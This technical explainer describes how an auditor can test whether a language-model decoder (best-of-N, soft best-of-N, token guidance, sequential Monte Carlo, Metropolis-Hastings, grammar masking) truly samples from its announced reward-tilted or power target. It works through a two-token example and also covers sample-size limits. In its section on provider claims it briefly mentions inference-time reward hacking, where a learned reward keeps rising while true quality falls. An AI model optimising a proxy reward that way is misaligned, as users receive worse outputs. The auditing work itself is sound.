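# Testing whether a deployed decoder samples from the policy it claims to follow

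## What does it mean to sample from a target policy?

Inference-time alignment methods steer a language model without retraining it, by using a separate procedure to change which of its possible responses reaches the user. Many of these methods come with a claim that the responses follow a particular probability distribution, which the provider has written down. To check this claim, an auditor first needs to know what that distribution is and what would count as deviating from it.

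A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response is the product of these probabilities for the tokens it contains. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) therefore treats the model as a distribution over complete sequences, each ending with an end-of-text token. The base model is this distribution before inference-time alignment, though its developer may already have fine-tuned it.

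A reward model is a second model that gives a number to each prompt-response pair. In the standard recipe, summarised in *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits the reward model so that the preferred response tends to get the higher number.

The decoder is everything that happens between the prompt and the delivered response. It may be as simple as drawing several candidates and returning the one with the highest reward. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) describes any such procedure as a map from one distribution over responses to another. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi et al., 2026) uses the same definition for methods as different as majority voting and Markov chain sampling. This definition is convenient for an auditor because, however complicated the code, there is some distribution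 q over delivered responses for each prompt. The question is whether q equals the announced target π.

### The reward-tilted target

The most common target comes from an optimisation problem. A provider who simply maximised expected reward would end up with a system that returns the single highest-scoring response every time, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model p:

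J(q) = E_q[r(y)] − beta · KL(q‖p)

Here r(y) is the reward of response y, and E_q is an average over responses from q. The KL divergence KL(q‖p) is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Beta sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the base model.

The best q has a closed form. Give each response the weight w(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/beta), let Z be the sum of the weights over all responses, and let π(y) = w(y)/Z. Then:

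1. Written out as a sum, J(q) = Σ q(y) · [r(y) − beta · log(q(y)/p(y))].
2. Since r(y) equals beta · log exp(r(y)/beta), the reward can move inside the logarithm: J(q) = −beta · Σ q(y) · log(q(y)/w(y)).
3. Replacing w(y) by Z · π(y) gives J(q) = beta · log Z − beta · KL(q‖π).

The term beta · log Z does not depend on q, and KL(q‖π) reaches its minimum of zero only at q = π, so the reward-tilted target π is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a compact version of this proof, and Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, trace the result to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s. Step 3 also shows that a decoder falls short of the best achievable J by exactly beta · KL(q‖π), as Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) note in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*. Maximising J and sampling accurately from π are therefore the same task.

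As beta shrinks towards zero, the target concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the base model can produce, and as beta grows, the target approaches the base model. An auditor should first check how a paper defines beta, because notation varies. Wang and colleagues multiply the reward by beta, so their beta is the reciprocal of the one above, and "beta = 10" would mean a strong tilt towards high reward in their paper but a weak one in Korbak's.

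### The normalising constant

Z is easy to define, but for text it has far too many terms to add up. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, a study of commercial language-model services, note that Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and that users often sample 250 tokens in long-form tasks. That makes about 10^1277 possible sequences. Most are gibberish, and Gao and colleagues expect language to put significant probability on only a few tokens at each position, but even two plausible tokens at each of 250 positions leave about 10^75 responses.

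Z also differs for every prompt (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024, *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*). Z is the average of exp(r(y)/beta) over responses from the base model, so a provider can estimate it by sampling. But if a rare response has a very large weight, the estimate will usually be too low until the sample includes that response.

Comparing two given responses doesn't require the normalizing constant, because it cancels in the ratio π(y)/π(y′), leaving p(y)/p(y′) · exp((r(y) − r(y′))/beta). Anyone with the base probabilities p and the rewards r can compute this ratio, and many samplers and statistical tests rely on it.

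### A two-token example

For example, suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and every response is two tokens long. The reward is 1 if the response ends in b and 0 otherwise. With beta = 1/ln 9 (about 0.455), the tilt multiplies the weight of responses ending in b by 9.

| Response | Base probability | Multiplier | Weight | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.132 |
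| ab | 0.05 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.132 |
| ba | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.074 |
| bb | 0.25 | 9 | 2.25 | 0.662 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | Z = 3.40 | 1.000 |

The reward depends only on the last token, but the target changes the distribution of the first token too. The base model starts with "a" half the time. Under the target, responses starting with "a" have a total weight of 0.90 out of 3.40, or a probability of 0.265. To sample the first token correctly, a decoder needs the total weight of all responses that start with each possible token. That sum is easy to compute here because there are only four responses, but for real text it is as hard to compute as Z.

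### Two further targets

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposes a target that needs no reward model, called the power distribution. It raises the base probability of the whole response to a power alpha above 1 and renormalises, so π(y) = p(y)^alpha / Z, where Z is now the sum of p(y)^alpha. With alpha = 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. Talwar and colleagues show that this is a reward-tilted target with reward beta · (alpha − 1) · log p(y). Wang and colleagues cover both cases with a single formula that weights each response by a power of its base probability times an exponential of its reward.

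Karan and Du prove that the power distribution differs from low-temperature sampling, though people often confuse the two. Low-temperature sampling raises each next-token probability to the power alpha and renormalises at every step. With the base probabilities above and alpha = 2, the power distribution gives aa a probability of 0.614, while low-temperature sampling gives it 0.494. Under low-temperature sampling, a and b remain equally likely as first tokens, because squaring equal probabilities leaves them equal. This step-by-step rule does not account for the fact that a leads to one very likely text and b to two moderately likely ones.

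The other target is the base model conditioned on a constraint. Korbak and colleagues use the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Responses with a curse get probability zero, and all others keep their relative probabilities. Z is then the base model's probability of satisfying the constraint. If the two-token texts must end in b, Z is 0.30, and the target gives ab probability 0.167 and bb probability 0.833. If the multiplier in the reward-tilted target is increased from 9 without limit, that target approaches the same distribution.

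### What the provider is claiming

A provider who announces a target policy may be claiming that the target is good, that the decoder approximates it, or that the outputs score well. These claims are easy to confuse, but an audit of sampling tests only the second. Korbak and colleagues emphasize that choosing a distribution is separate from sampling from it, because either can fail while the other succeeds.

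Whether the target is good depends largely on the reward. Like most theory, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment (2026)* assumes a true reward that nobody can query in practice, so the decoder uses a learned substitute. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models (2025)* defines the resulting failure, in which the substitute reward keeps rising but the true reward falls once alignment passes some strength. Even a perfect sampler can fail this way, because the problem is in the distribution it samples from. Separately, the power distribution can favor short texts, which tend to have higher probability than long ones. When Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, to match the power distribution closely, the model collapsed into overly short responses.

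A good benchmark score is weak evidence that a sampler closely approximates its target distribution. In experiments by Talwar and colleagues, a published sampler for the power distribution raised a model's score from 39.0% to 70.6% on 500 competition mathematics problems, although their diagnostics indicated that it was not reaching that distribution. A cruder method that periodically kept the most likely partial responses scored 70.0%. On another model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, their own closer approximation scored 43.6%, below the published sampler's 46.6%. These results cover only small models and one main setting of alpha, but they show that accuracy does not always rise with fidelity to the target.

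The two-token example shows why an average score cannot confirm that a decoder samples from the target. Under the target, the average reward is 0.794. A decoder that always returns bb earns the maximum reward, 1.00, but is plainly not sampling from the target. Another decoder might swap the probabilities of ab and bb, producing ab 66.2% of the time and bb 13.2%. Its average reward is also 0.794, even though its distribution is badly wrong. An average that differs from the target's by more than sampling error is evidence against a decoder, but many wrong distributions have the same average as the target.

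The penalised objective J would be more informative. The decoder that always returns bb gets J = 0.369, while the target gets 0.557. But computing J requires the probabilities the whole decoder assigns to its outputs, and computing its maximum possible value, beta · log Z, requires Z.

### How far apart are two distributions?

To quantify how far a decoder is from its target policy, we need a measure of distance between probability distributions. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) reviews ten such measures, two of which matter most here.

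The total variation distance between two distributions q and π is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For a countable set of responses, it equals half the sum of |q(y) − π(y)|. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no response in common. If the distance is 0.01, the probability of any event, such as "the response contains a curse" or "the response is over 500 words", differs by at most one percentage point between the two distributions. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) state the guarantee for their sampler in terms of this distance in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*.

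KL divergence ranges from zero to infinity, and Gibbs and Su caution that it is not a true metric, since KL(q‖π) and KL(π‖q) generally differ. KL(q‖π) averages over the decoder's responses and is large when the decoder often returns responses that are rare under the target. KL(π‖q) averages over the target's responses and is large when the decoder rarely returns responses that the target would produce. Zhao and colleagues recommend estimating both, partly because a decoder that drops whole classes of response may still have an acceptable KL(q‖π).

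The table below compares three wrong decoders with the reward-tilted target of the two-token example.

| Decoder | Average reward | Total variation | KL(q‖π) | KL(π‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, unchanged | 0.300 | 0.494 | 0.565 | 0.521 |
| Always returns bb | 1.000 | 0.338 | 0.413 | infinite |
| ab and bb exchanged | 0.794 | 0.529 | 0.852 | 0.852 |

Of the three decoders, the one that always returns bb is closest to the target by total variation and by KL(q‖π), but its KL(π‖q) is infinite because it never produces three responses that the target allows. A published guarantee therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure it uses and, for KL, in which direction.

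### The vocabulary of tests

An auditor normally has a finite sample of responses, and even a perfect decoder's sample will differ from the target policy by chance. Hypothesis tests account for this variation. Gao and colleagues define the terms for these tests on language-model outputs in a study of whether online services deliver the model they advertise, and the same terms apply to decoders.

The null hypothesis is that the decoder's distribution equals the target on the prompts in the audit. A test computes a number from the sample and rejects the null hypothesis if that number would be too surprising were the hypothesis true. The false-positive rate is the probability of rejecting when the decoder is correct, and auditors set a limit on it in advance, often 5%. Detection power is the probability of rejecting when the decoder misses its target. It depends on the sample size, the number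 the test computes, and how the decoder is wrong.

Suppose an auditor draws ten responses in the two-token example, counts those that end in b, and rejects if there are five or fewer. The false-positive rate is 3.7%, the probability that a correct decoder produces a count that low. If the provider has served the unchanged base model instead, the test rejects with probability 95%. The test's power against the decoder that exchanges ab and bb is only 3.7%, the same as the false-positive rate. A larger sample would not help, because that decoder ends its texts in b exactly as often as it should. The test never rejects the decoder that always returns bb.

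Exact equality is also a stricter standard than most providers set themselves, since they usually claim that their decoders approximate the target. With enough samples, a sufficiently sensitive test will reject a decoder whose error is too small for any user to notice. An auditor who wants to tolerate such errors has to specify beforehand how large an error would matter, measured in total variation or in a stated direction of KL divergence.

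## Why do decoders miss their targets?

A test's power depends on how a decoder is wrong, so an auditor needs to know which errors to expect. To save compute, practical decoders approximate Z and similar sums over possible continuations, using a handful of candidates, a learned estimate or a limited number of random steps. These approximations cause errors even when the code has no bugs.

### Best-of-N

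Best-of-N draws N independent responses from the base model, scores each one with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring response. Its output distribution has an exact formula. For a response y, let F(y) be the probability that a base-model response scores no higher than y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. All N candidates score no higher than y with probability F(y)^N, and all of them score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^N. The difference is the probability that the best score equals y's score. If no two responses have the same reward, that is the probability of returning y, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove:

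q(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

If several responses tie and the decoder returns whichever it drew first, they share this probability in proportion to their base probabilities.

In the two-token example, the probability that all four candidates end in *a* is 0.7^4 = 0.240. Best-of-4 therefore returns a text ending in *b* with probability 0.760, compared with 0.794 under the target. Both distributions keep the base proportions within each reward level, so the total variation distance between them is the difference between these two probabilities, 0.034.

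Best-of-4 samples exactly from a slightly weaker tilt, with a multiplier of 7.38 instead of 9 (beta = 0.50 instead of 0.455). With two reward levels, best-of-N always matches some reward-tilted distribution. Both methods keep the original proportions within each level, so they can differ only in the split between levels, and some value of beta produces any split that favours the higher level.

With three reward levels, a single beta has to match two proportions. Suppose three responses have base probability 1/3 each and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Best-of-2 returns them with probabilities 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9. Going from reward 0 to 1 triples the probability, but going from 1 to 2 multiplies it by only 5/3. A reward-tilted distribution would use the same factor for both steps. They differ because best-of-N depends only on the ranking of the rewards. If the top reward were 100 instead of 2, the best-of-2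 probabilities would stay the same, while the target with beta = 1 would give the top response almost all the probability.

For long texts, where each response has a tiny probability and ties are rare, the formula becomes N · F(y)^(N−1) · p(y), the form that Takakura and colleagues use. This is also a reward-tilted distribution, but its reward is log F(y), the logarithm of the response's percentile, and its beta is 1/(N−1). It matches the announced target only if log F(y) rises linearly with the announced reward, at the right slope. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient when independent draws never tie. There is no obvious reason for a learned reward model's scores to meet this condition.

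### When does best-of-N approach the tilted target?

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) make a theoretical case for best-of-N on long sequences in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*. They study a simplified model that draws each of m tokens independently from the same distribution, with a reward that adds up over tokens. They compare best-of-N with the reward-tilted distribution whose KL divergence from the base model is m · δ, for some fixed δ per token. If N = exp(m · δ), the two distributions have nearly the same expected reward as m grows. Best-of-N also stays within the same KL budget. Since a decoder's shortfall in J is beta times its KL divergence from the target, Yang and colleagues conclude that best-of-N must be close to the tilted distribution. This doesn't contradict the earlier example of a badly wrong decoder with the right average reward, because the argument needs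 the KL budget as well as the reward.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to Markovian text, where each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens and the reward is a sum of local terms. They show that, again with N = exp(m · δ), the KL divergence from best-of-N to the tilted distribution, divided by m, goes to zero.

This gives an auditor limited reassurance, for two reasons. First, even if the divergence per token vanishes as responses get longer, the total divergence can keep growing, for instance as the square root of the length, and a test on whole responses could still tell the distributions apart. Second, the required number of candidates, N, grows exponentially with length. Yang and colleagues illustrate their result with δ = 0.11 and ten tokens, which needs about three candidates, but the same δ over 250 tokens would need almost 900 billion.

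Increasing N while the announced beta stays fixed can also move the decoder away from its target. In the two-token example, best-of-16 ends in b 99.7% of the time, and its distance from the target is 0.203. Reward hacking is a separate risk of increasing N. Huang, Block and colleagues found that accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose and then fell as N increased (*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, 2025).

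Developers often quote the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model as log N − (N−1)/N. Beirami and colleagues show that this formula is only an upper bound. For best-of-4 in the two-token example, the formula gives 0.636, while the true value is 0.449. Both values measure distance from the base model, not from the target.

### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N also draws N candidates, but it then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/beta). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives its exact output law:

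q(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/beta) · E[1/Ẑ]

Here Ẑ is the average of exp(r/beta) over y and N−1 independent draws from the base model. The target has the same form with 1/Z in place of E[1/Ẑ], so the whole error comes from estimating Z with a few candidates. Because y is one of the candidates, a high-reward y inflates its own Ẑ and gets too little probability.

The table compares the two methods in the two-token example, where the target probability of ending in b is 0.794.

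| N | Best-of-N: ends in b | Distance | Soft best-of-N: ends in b | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.494 | 0.300 | 0.494 |
| 4 | 0.760 | 0.034 | 0.628 | 0.166 |
| 16 | 0.997 | 0.203 | 0.765 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.206 | 0.790 | 0.004 |

With four candidates, plain best-of-N happens to be closer to the target. Only soft best-of-N converges to it.

The number of candidates needed depends heavily on beta. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that KL(π‖q) is at most sinh²(1/(2 · beta))/N. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.01 with this bound requires 28 candidates at beta = 1, but about 550,000 at beta = 0.1. The bound is a worst case, and many base models will need fewer candidates, but a provider who claims a strong tilt (a small beta) and draws 16 should not expect to come close to the target policy.

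The auditor should also check which target the selection rule approximates. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, separate the error due to finite N from the choice of weighting and describe an alternative that weights responses by the reward itself, with negative values set to zero, instead of by its exponential. In the two-token example, that rule assigns zero probability to texts ending in "a", however many candidates it uses. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) derives tighter bounds for soft best-of-N with finite N, but these bounds limit divergence from the base model, so a decoder can satisfy them and still miss its target.

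### Token-by-token reward guidance

A decoder can avoid generating many complete candidates by applying the reward as it generates text. Ideally, it uses a value function V, which averages exp(r/beta) over the base model's completions of a partial response. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a decoder samples exactly from the target if it picks each token with probability proportional to the base probability times the value of the resulting text. In the two-token example, V(a) = 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 9 = 1.8 and V(b) = 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 9 = 5.0. The base model starts with either token half the time, so the decoder picks a first with probability 1.8/6.8 = 0.265, which matches the target.

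If the guidance instead acts only at the last token, when the reward becomes visible, the decoder draws the first token from the unchanged base model and applies the multiplier of 9 to the second.

| Response | Guided decoder | Target |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.25 | 0.132 |
| ab | 0.25 | 0.132 |
| ba | 0.05 | 0.074 |
| bb | 0.45 | 0.662 |

The total variation distance between the decoder's distribution and the target is 0.235. The second-token conditionals all match the target's. After a, the two endings are equally likely, and after b, the second token is b 90% of the time. Only the first-token split is wrong, at 50/50 instead of 26.5/73.5. An auditor who checked only the second-token conditionals would therefore find no error.

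The guided decoder misses its target because it normalises locally, while the target is normalised globally. The target divides the weight of every text by the same constant, Z = 3.40. The decoder renormalises separately after each opening, so it divides the weights of texts starting with a by 1.8 and those of texts starting with b by 5.0. Texts with a poor opening get too much probability because their weights are divided by a smaller constant. Low-temperature sampling differs from the power distribution for the same reason.

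Computing V exactly is usually intractable, so developers train a model to estimate it. Small errors in the estimate can accumulate. Rohatgi and colleagues consider a base model that picks a, b or c with equal probability and a target that forbids c. Their value function is correct except that it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest token is a. With ε = 0.1, the decoder writes a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Its total variation distance from the target is about 0.06 for ten tokens and about 0.55 for a thousand. In another example, the value function is correct but lags by one token, so it gives every possible next token the same value and the decoder samples from the base model.

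A reward model trained only on complete responses is a poor substitute for V. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proposes training on partial responses as well, but proves that the resulting policy is a ratio of two different tilted policies rather than the single reward-tilted target. The paper also shows that obtaining a token-by-token policy equivalent to that target is intractable.

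A related failure occurs in image generators. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, analyse a model with two equally likely, well-separated clusters of outputs and a reward that penalises one of them by a constant amount. Guidance that estimates the value function from any finite number of samples leaves the split at 50/50, although the target can put nearly everything in the better cluster. Running the guided model n times and keeping the best output picks the better cluster with probability 1 − 2^(−n). This moves the split toward the target but can overshoot it, because the probability does not depend on the size of the penalty.

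### Grammar masks and truncated vocabularies

Grammar-constrained decoding makes a model produce valid code or structured data. At each step, the decoder removes the tokens that would make a valid output impossible and renormalises over the rest. The natural target is the base model's distribution conditioned on validity, but this masking can miss it. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Parser Already Knows*, using a grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-digit binary string starting with 1. If the base model gives all five-digit strings equal probability, each of the 17 valid strings should have probability 1/17. Under masking, the first digit is 0 half the time and the remaining digits must then be 0000, so 00000 gets probability 1/2.

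The missing factor is the probability that the base model, sampling without the mask, would complete the text validly after each candidate token. A mask checks only whether this probability is zero. In the two-token example where texts must end in b, both first tokens pass the check, and masking returns ab and bb with probability 0.5 each. The correct probabilities are 0.167 and 0.833, so the distance between the two distributions is 0.333. Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate the missing factor from the grammar parser's state, which reduces the error but does not remove it.

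Masked diffusion models start with every position blank and fill in a few at a time. Their decoders may miss the target distribution even when the calculation at each step is exact. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues, 2026) studies a decoder that draws a complete valid text at each step, with exactly the right probability given the model's current predictions. The decoder keeps only some of the new tokens and discards the rest. The model then revises its predictions for the remaining blanks, which changes how likely each partial text is to lead to a valid one. The final distribution is generally biased because the earlier choices relied on the old predictions.

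Truncation is a simpler source of error, and providers may forget to mention it. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable next tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p, as *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) defines them. Both then renormalise. In the two-token example, the base model assigns probability 0.9 to a second a after the first, so top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only that token and never generates ab. Soft best-of-N applied to these candidates would never return ab, however large N was. It would converge to a distribution at distance 0.132 from the target, with infinite KL(π‖q).

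Renormalising token by token adds a second distortion. Top-p sampling here returns aa with probability 0.5, whereas removing ab from the base distribution and rescaling the other three texts together would give it 0.474. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) built approximate samplers for globally normalised versions of top-k and top-p. In most of their configurations, these samplers performed worse than the local versions, so a developer may have good reason to keep the distortion. But the provider should then announce a target that includes it.

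### Sequential Monte Carlo with finitely many particles

Sequential Monte Carlo generates several partial responses, called particles, in parallel. At each token it does the following:

1. It extends each particle with a token from a proposal distribution g, often the base model.
2. It gives each particle a weight.
3. It resamples the particles in proportion to their weights, which duplicates promising ones and drops others.

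Zhao and colleagues give the weight update for a particle that has just added token s_t to the text s_<t:

w_t = [p(s_t | s_<t) / g(s_t | s_<t)] · [ψ_t(s_≤t) / ψ_{t−1}(s_<t)]

Here ψ is an estimate of the value function, up to a constant, and exp(r/beta) replaces it at the last token. The estimates cancel when the weights along a complete response are multiplied. Suppose the base model is the proposal and exp(r/beta) = 9 for the text ab. If ψ(a) = 1.8, the weights are 1.8 and 9/1.8 = 5, whose product is 9. With a bad estimate of ψ(a) = 3, the weights are 3 and 3, and the product is still 9. Errors in ψ therefore affect how many particles the method needs, but not the distribution it approaches with unlimited particles.

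Using few particles causes an error even when ψ is perfect. In the two-token example, suppose four particles draw their first tokens from the base model and are then resampled with weights of 1.8 or 5.0. A resampled particle starts with token a with probability 0.318 instead of 0.265. Sometimes all four happen to draw the same first token, and resampling cannot bring back the other. Choosing tokens directly with the same value function would give exactly 0.265. Zhao and colleagues include ψ in the proposal itself, which removes this error to the extent that ψ is accurate.

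In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) bound the error for responses of H tokens when the base model is the proposal. Suppose the target never makes a next token more than C times as likely as the base model does, and D bounds the chi-squared divergence (a measure of distance that is sensitive to large probability ratios) between the true and estimated distributions over partial responses. With N particles, the total variation distance from the target is then at most H · √(C · (D + 1)/N). For 250 tokens, C = 2 and a perfect value function, this bound requires 12.5 million particles to guarantee a distance of at most 0.1. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but Golowich and colleagues also prove that standard sequential Monte Carlo can require on the order of √H particles even with perfect values. They avoid this particular problem by adding a rejection step.

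In the experiments, C and D (both measured through KL-based substitutes) predicted the sampling error well when a model with one prompt had to imitate the same model with another prompt. On mathematics problems, however, a larger estimated divergence often went with higher accuracy. A provider who tunes the number of particles or the value function for accuracy may therefore make the sampling worse.

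### Metropolis-Hastings stopped early

Metropolis-Hastings starts with one complete response and repeatedly revises it. Some decoders combine it with particles: *Sampling for Quality* (2026) adds Metropolis-Hastings steps to sequential Monte Carlo to restore variety after resampling. From the current response y, the decoder proposes a new response y′ with probability g(y′|y) and accepts it with probability

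A = min{1, [w(y′) · g(y|y′)] / [w(y) · g(y′|y)]}

where w is the unnormalised target weight. If the decoder rejects the proposal, it keeps y for another step. Z cancels in the ratio, so every step is exactly computable. The target is then a stationary distribution of the process: a response that already follows the target still follows it after any number of steps. If the proposals can reach every response, the process also approaches the target from any starting point, apart from special cases in which it cycles. But the decoder has to stop at some point, and until then its output still depends on where it started.

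Suppose the decoder in the two-token example starts with a base-model response and draws each proposal from the base model. It always accepts a change from a text ending in a to one ending in b, and accepts the reverse with probability 1/9. The distance from the target starts at 0.494 and is multiplied by 0.622 at each step. It is 0.119 after three steps, when the decoder has drawn four responses in total, and 0.004 after ten steps.

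The factor comes from K, the largest ratio of target probability to base probability. After n steps, the distance is at most (1 − 1/K)^n, and here K = 9/3.4 = 2.65. Rohatgi and colleagues note that K can reach 2^H for a response of H tokens, even when the target at most doubles the probability of each token. With K that large, proposing whole new responses would take far too many steps, so practical samplers usually revise part of the current one.

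Revising only part of a response can also make a decoder miss its target. Suppose the two-token decoder draws a response from the base model and then revises only the last token. Each step follows the acceptance rule, and the second token soon has the right distribution given the first. But the first token never changes, so the process settles on aa 0.25, ab 0.25, ba 0.05 and bb 0.45, the same distribution that late guidance produced. Running it longer would leave the distance at 0.235. A sampler that sometimes revises from the beginning can in principle correct this. However, such a revision usually replaces the whole response, and if the decoder rejects nearly all of these proposals, its openings may still be close to the base model's when it stops.

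## What access and how many samples does a test need?

An auditor of a real decoder starts with the provider's claim, which may be a single sentence in a paper or on a product page, and whatever access the provider allows. The claim may be too vague to test, the access may be too limited, or the test may require too many responses.

### What the provider must state

A claim is testable once it fixes the target weight of every response to every prompt it covers. For a reward-tilted target or a power distribution, the provider has to state:

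- the base model's exact version, including its numerical precision;
- the reward model's version and the scale of its scores, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta;
- beta and the formula it appears in, or alpha for a power distribution;
- any top-k or top-p truncation, and whether the target rescales token by token or over whole responses;
- the length limit, and whether the target includes responses that the limit cuts off;
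- the system prompt, because hidden instructions change the base probability of every response;
- the tokenisation, because several token sequences can spell the same text, and an auditor who sees only text has to know whether to add up their probabilities;
- the prompts that the claim covers.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies whether commercial services deliver the advertised model, and it builds the last item into its null hypothesis. The hypothesis requires equality for every prompt in a given prompt distribution, so a failure on one kind of prompt makes it false.

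Even a complete list can leave the base model ambiguous. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models, using the same weights of the small open model Qwen3-0.6B. Over 500 tokens with top-20 truncation, the total variation distance between the programs' outputs was 0.586. About half of that distance came from responses containing a token that one program's truncation had removed. On tokens that both programs kept, the log-probabilities typically differed by only about 0.05, but 500 such differences, if independent, would add up to about 1.1, enough to change a response's probability by a factor of three.

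The distance rose to 0.86 with top-5 truncation and fell to 0.45 with top-100. It also varied by prompt, from 0.37 for a coding task to 0.59 for a story. An auditor who computes the target with one program and tests a decoder running on another could therefore reject an honest provider. To prevent this, the provider should name the software and its settings, or claim only to be within a distance of the policy that is large enough to allow for this variation.

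### A claim that fits any output

A provider might say only that its outputs are "approximately KL-optimal", meaning close to the distribution that maximises J. Any decoder that returns only responses the base model can produce fits this description for some choice of reward. Let q be the decoder's distribution and p the base model's, and define the reward as r(y) = beta · log(q(y)/p(y)), or minus infinity where q(y) is zero. The target weight p(y) · exp(r(y)/beta) then equals q(y), so the decoder samples exactly from the target distribution for that reward.

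In the two-token example, the decoder that swaps ab and bb is badly wrong for the announced reward. But it is exactly optimal, with the same beta, for a reward that gives 1.73 to ab, 0.27 to bb and 0 to the other two texts. Without a named reward model, no output could disprove the provider's claim.

A claim that names the reward but not beta is partly testable. The unchanged base model would pass, because it is the limit as beta grows very large. But aa and ba have the same reward, so their probabilities stay in the ratio 0.45 to 0.25 for every beta, and an auditor could reject a decoder that changes this ratio. A claim that the decoder "approximately" follows the policy also needs to give a distance measure and a maximum distance, since any two distributions are within total variation distance 1 of each other.

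### Levels of access

The table lists six kinds of access. An auditor may have several at once.

| Access | What the auditor obtains | Tests it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Delivered responses | Comparison with exact target samples, if the auditor can produce them; checks of a test quantity whose target distribution is known |
| Base-model probabilities | p(y) for any response | Tests based on weight ratios, for a power distribution |
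| Reward scores | r(y) for any response | Comparison of average rewards; with p(y), tests based on weight ratios for a reward-tilted target, including Stein tests |
| Continuation from a chosen prefix | The decoder's samples after a fixed opening | Conditional tests; estimates of q(y), if the decoder works token by token |
| All candidates and weights | Every draft, with its score | Recalculation of the selection step; effective sample size; some bounds on the distance |
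| Random seeds | The random choices behind a run | Replay of that run |

Of the eleven commercial providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, four returned no log-probabilities, two returned them only for a single token at each position, and five returned them for the top 5 or 20 tokens. Several major providers had removed or restricted a feature for adjusting token probabilities after researchers used it to reconstruct the full next-token distribution.

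Log-probabilities from a service usually describe the underlying model, not the whole decoder. In the two-token example, the base model gives bb a probability of 0.25, but best-of-4 returns it with probability 0.633. The interface can also introduce errors. Price and colleagues found that SGLang's function for scoring a complete text assigned probability zero to 37% of the responses SGLang had just generated. They avoided the problem by forcing SGLang to regenerate each response token by token and recording each token's probability.

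Even large differences may be hard to detect from text alone. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish four open models from copies with lower numerical precision, using 10,000 training outputs from each version. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as guessing. This does not prove that the distributions were close. The best possible accuracy on a single response is (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between the distributions. For the two programs that Price and colleagues compared, the best possible accuracy would be 79%, but reaching it requires knowing which program gives the response the higher probability.

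### The sample-size barrier

If an auditor has only text, a test that catches every decoder at total variation distance ε or more from the target needs on the order of √k/ε² samples in the worst case, where k is the number of possible responses. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (2025) summarises this result from distribution testing.

The square root arises because the test depends on repeated responses. Suppose the target gives k responses equal probability, and a faulty decoder samples uniformly from a random half of them that the auditor doesn't know. The decoder's distance from the target is 0.5. Until a response repeats, the auditor sees only distinct texts, as they would from a correct decoder. Any two samples match with probability 1/k under the target and 2/k under the faulty decoder. Since n samples contain about n²/2 pairs, matches start to appear only when n is around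 √k.

The next table applies the formula to a 50-token response, leaving out constant factors.

| Plausible tokens per position | Possible responses | Samples for distance 0.5 | Samples for distance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 130 million | 3.4 billion |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10^65 | 1.3 × 10^33 | 3.4 × 10^34 |
| 128,256 (Llama-3's full vocabulary) | about 10^255 | about 10^128 | about 10^130 |

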